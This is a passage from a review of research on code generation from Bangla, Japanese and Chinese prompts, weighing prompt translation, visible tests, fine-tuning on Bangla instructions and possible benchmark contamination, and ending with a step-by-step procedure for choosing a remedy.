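| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Grok-3 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.4 | 65.6 | 69.0 |

Visible tests added 14 to 19 points, and repair added another 1 to 3. Translation had added 6 points for Qwen, the only model also tested in Bangla. Much of the benefit of tests is unrelated to language. For example, one program had the right logic but failed because its function had the wrong name, and a visible test would have included the right one.

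The largest gain these teams report is also the least convincing. In *CUET_Expelliarmus at BLP2025 Task 2*, Shahrier, Rashid and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from about 11 percent with Bangla prompts and tests to 87 percent with "refined" English ones. But the refinement also spelled out the function's name, its parameter types and what it should return. The 11 percent score is also suspiciously low. In *BanglaForge*, the same model solved about 60 percent of the development tasks from Bangla prompts with a few solved examples and no tests. Shahrier and colleagues limited prompts to 512 tokens and replies to 1,024, which may have cut off more of the Bangla runs than the English ones.

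### Translation on contest problems

The 2026 study by Tokumasu and colleagues allows a full three-way comparison for Japanese. They translated AtCoder's Japanese problems into English with several tools and did not correct the translations. The table shows the percentage of Python problems solved, averaged over the four difficulty levels.

| Model | Original English | Japanese | Google Translate, into English | GPT-4o, into English |
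|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.9 | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini | 74.5 | 82.4 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 64.9 | 62.9 |

Translating the prompt closed most or all of the gap for the two small models, while GPT-4o had no gap. Some of the programs Qwen wrote from Japanese prompts may have been incomplete, in which case translation also avoided that problem.

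Across all translations from Japanese and Chinese into English, Tokumasu and colleagues report a median gain of 3.2 points for the open models and a median loss of 5.3 points for the closed ones, among which they count DeepSeek. But the three closed models differ greatly. GPT-4o's median loss was only 1.1 points. o3-mini did about as well on prompts translated into English as on the original English prompts, so its loss reflects its unusually high Japanese score.

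DeepSeek's result is hard to explain. It solved 79.9 percent of level C problems when given the original English, but only 42 to 55 percent when given translations. GPT-4o solved 71 to 77 percent from the same translations, so the translations can't have been very bad. Until someone checks DeepSeek's raw replies, the loss of 5.3 points is not a good reason to avoid translation with strong models.

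On LeetCode, translating prompts into English raised scores by a median of 6.2 points for closed models and 6.3 for open ones. DeepSeek solved 69 problems from the Japanese prompts, 83 after Google Translate put them into English, and 85 from the English prompts. However, some translated prompts led to better results than any original. Llama solved nine of the 16 easy problems from LeetCode's own English text and ten from its Chinese text, but 13 after Google translated the Japanese version into English. This could be chance, or something else may have changed between the runs. Rerunning the original prompts alongside the translations would have helped show which. On BigCodeBench, the median gains were only 2.4 points for closed models and 0.2 for open ones.

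### Whether a model should translate for itself

A model that misreads a prompt when writing code may misread it the same way when translating it. Tokumasu and colleagues report that, in Wang and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese, translation by the code model widened the gap between the languages, while external translation tools narrowed it.

Newer results are more favourable to having models translate their own prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gained 7 points when it translated Bangla prompts itself, and a different team measured about the same gain for it with GPT-4o's translations. On AtCoder problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with its own translations than with Google's. Wang and colleagues tested older code models, which may have been poor translators.

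Self-translation can also help locate the failure. If a model's own translation raises its score as much as a better translator's does, the model could read the Bangla but didn't make full use of it while writing code. Qwen's results suggest this, though the tests may have helped its translator. If only the external translation helps, as one would expect for Phi-4, the model has trouble reading the Bangla.

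### Training on Bangla instructions

For *TigerCoder*, Raihan and colleagues built three datasets of 100,000 Bangla instructions, each paired with a Python program.

| Dataset | Source of the instructions | Source of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| SI (self-instruct) | Experts wrote 5,000 in Bangla, and GPT-4o generated more like them | GPT-4o |
| Syn (synthetic) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them in Bangla | The same two models |
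| TE (translated) | NLLB translated English instructions from Evol-Instruct | The original dataset |

The team kept a generated program if its syntax was valid and, at least for SI, it ran without an error. Neither check shows that the program follows the instruction. For TE, they kept only translations with high CometKiwi and BERTScore values.

They then fine-tuned TigerLLM, their general Bangla model, on the data. Training took about 96 hours on a single Nvidia A100. The table shows pass@1 with Bangla prompts.

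| Model | mHumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| TigerLLM 1B | 61 | 65 |
| TigerCoder 1B | 69 | 74 |
| TigerLLM 9B | 63 | 61 |
| TigerCoder 9B | 75 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 69 |

According to the paper's summary, pass@1 improved by 11 to 18 percent over earlier models. But in its results, the 9B model gains 11 and 13 percentage points over the best earlier score on each benchmark, and the 1B model gains 5. The 18 comes from pass@100 on MBPP. The comparison with TigerLLM is a better measure of the training's effect. Training raised the 9B model's score by 12 points on mHumanEval and 21 on MBPP.

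Competition results partly support the starting scores in *TigerCoder*. Dewan and Rifat measured 58.6 percent for TigerLLM 9B on the final tasks in Bangla, close to the 61 percent in *TigerCoder*. For the 1B model, Agarwala and colleagues measured only 18 percent, compared with 65 percent in *TigerCoder*, and Islam and colleagues had also found a very low score. The baseline for the 9B model's gains is therefore more reliable than the 1B model's.

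Raihan and colleagues also trained the models on each dataset alone and in every combination. SI and TE each helped more than Syn. All three together gave the best results overall, though the 9B model did just as well on mHumanEval with only SI and TE. The combinations contain two or three times as many examples as a single dataset, so their advantage could come from more varied data or just from more data. Comparing mixtures with a fixed total of 100,000 examples could separate the two effects.

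The paper gives no English scores for TigerCoder, so it is unknown whether the training closed the gap. TigerCoder 9B solves more MBPP tasks in Bangla than TigerLLM 9B did in English (82 percent versus 71), but training on 300,000 programs probably improved its results from English prompts too. The experiment also didn't include a copy of the model trained on the same programs with English instructions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the Bangla instructions.

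### Whether the training data resembles the tests

Some of the gain may come from tasks nearly identical to those in the benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP were probably in the training data of GPT-4o and Claude, so these models could easily produce close copies when asked for exercises on lists, strings and sorting. Matton and colleagues found many equivalents of HumanEval tasks in the evol-instruct data used for WizardCoder, and TE comes from a dataset also called evol-instruct.

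Raihan and colleagues filtered out instructions that were too similar to others in their data, but they don't report checking for overlap with the test tasks. The 9B model's larger gain on MBPP is consistent with such overlap, because MBPP's short, common exercises are easy to reproduce by accident, but it doesn't prove that any occurred.

The results in other programming languages could be evidence against copying. All the training programs are in Python, yet the 9B model's score on mHumanEval in Ruby doubled from 26 to 52 percent. But the scores for these other languages have the suspiciously regular differences described earlier, and pass@k falls in some of those rows too.

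A better check would search the 300,000 programs for matches with the reference solutions, as Riddell and colleagues did for StarCoderBase, and compare the gains on tasks with and without a match. Tasks written after the training data would be an even stronger test.

### Transfer through a multilingual encoder

Another approach needs no Bangla code data. Tokumasu and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues (not the team behind *Language Ranker*) that used LASER, an encoder that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in different languages. A component called a projection then converts these vectors into input for the code model. A projection that works for English sentences should also work for their translations, because their vectors are similar.

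Li and colleagues translated MBPP into Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Hindi, and found that the method improved results in several languages. They did not test Bangla. The method requires access to the model's input layer, which rules out most commercial models. A sentence vector may also blur distinctions such as "at most" versus "less than", which matter more in coding tasks than in ordinary text. A separate test on tasks that depend on one exact condition would help check this.

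### A procedure for choosing a remedy

A team that builds a coding tool for Bangla speakers could choose as follows.

1. Collect requests that Bangla speakers have actually written. Have bilingual programmers write an equivalent English version and hidden tests for each. About 300 tasks are enough to detect a gap of roughly 7 points.

2. Run several models on the Bangla, English and machine-translated versions with the same settings. Include the strongest model the team can afford. Switching from Phi-4 to Gemma 3 raised the Bangla score on mHumanEval by 54 points in *TigerCoder*, far more than translation adds for most models.

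3. Add tests and a repair step before working on the language. Ask the user for one example of an input and the expected result, and let the model run its program. Measure this in Bangla and English, since it helps in both.

4. If translation still gives a clear gain, use a strong general model as the translator and not NLLB. Show it the function name and the user's example, and give it a glossary of technical terms, as *BanglaForge* does. That system also keeps the Bangla text next to the translation, so the code model can still find a condition that the translator dropped.

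5. If translation gives no clear gain, send the Bangla prompt directly. Translation costs time and money, and it can introduce new mistakes. The repair step won't reliably catch them, because Asib and colleagues found that it rarely fixed failures caused by mistranslation.

6. Consider training only if the tool has to run on a small local model that remains weak after these steps. Train a second copy on the same programs with English instructions, remove anything that resembles the test tasks, and compare both copies in both languages. If the copy trained on English instructions does just as well in Bangla, the team doesn't need to pay for more Bangla data.

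7. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. A translation step that helped an older model may do nothing for its successor, or make its results worse.
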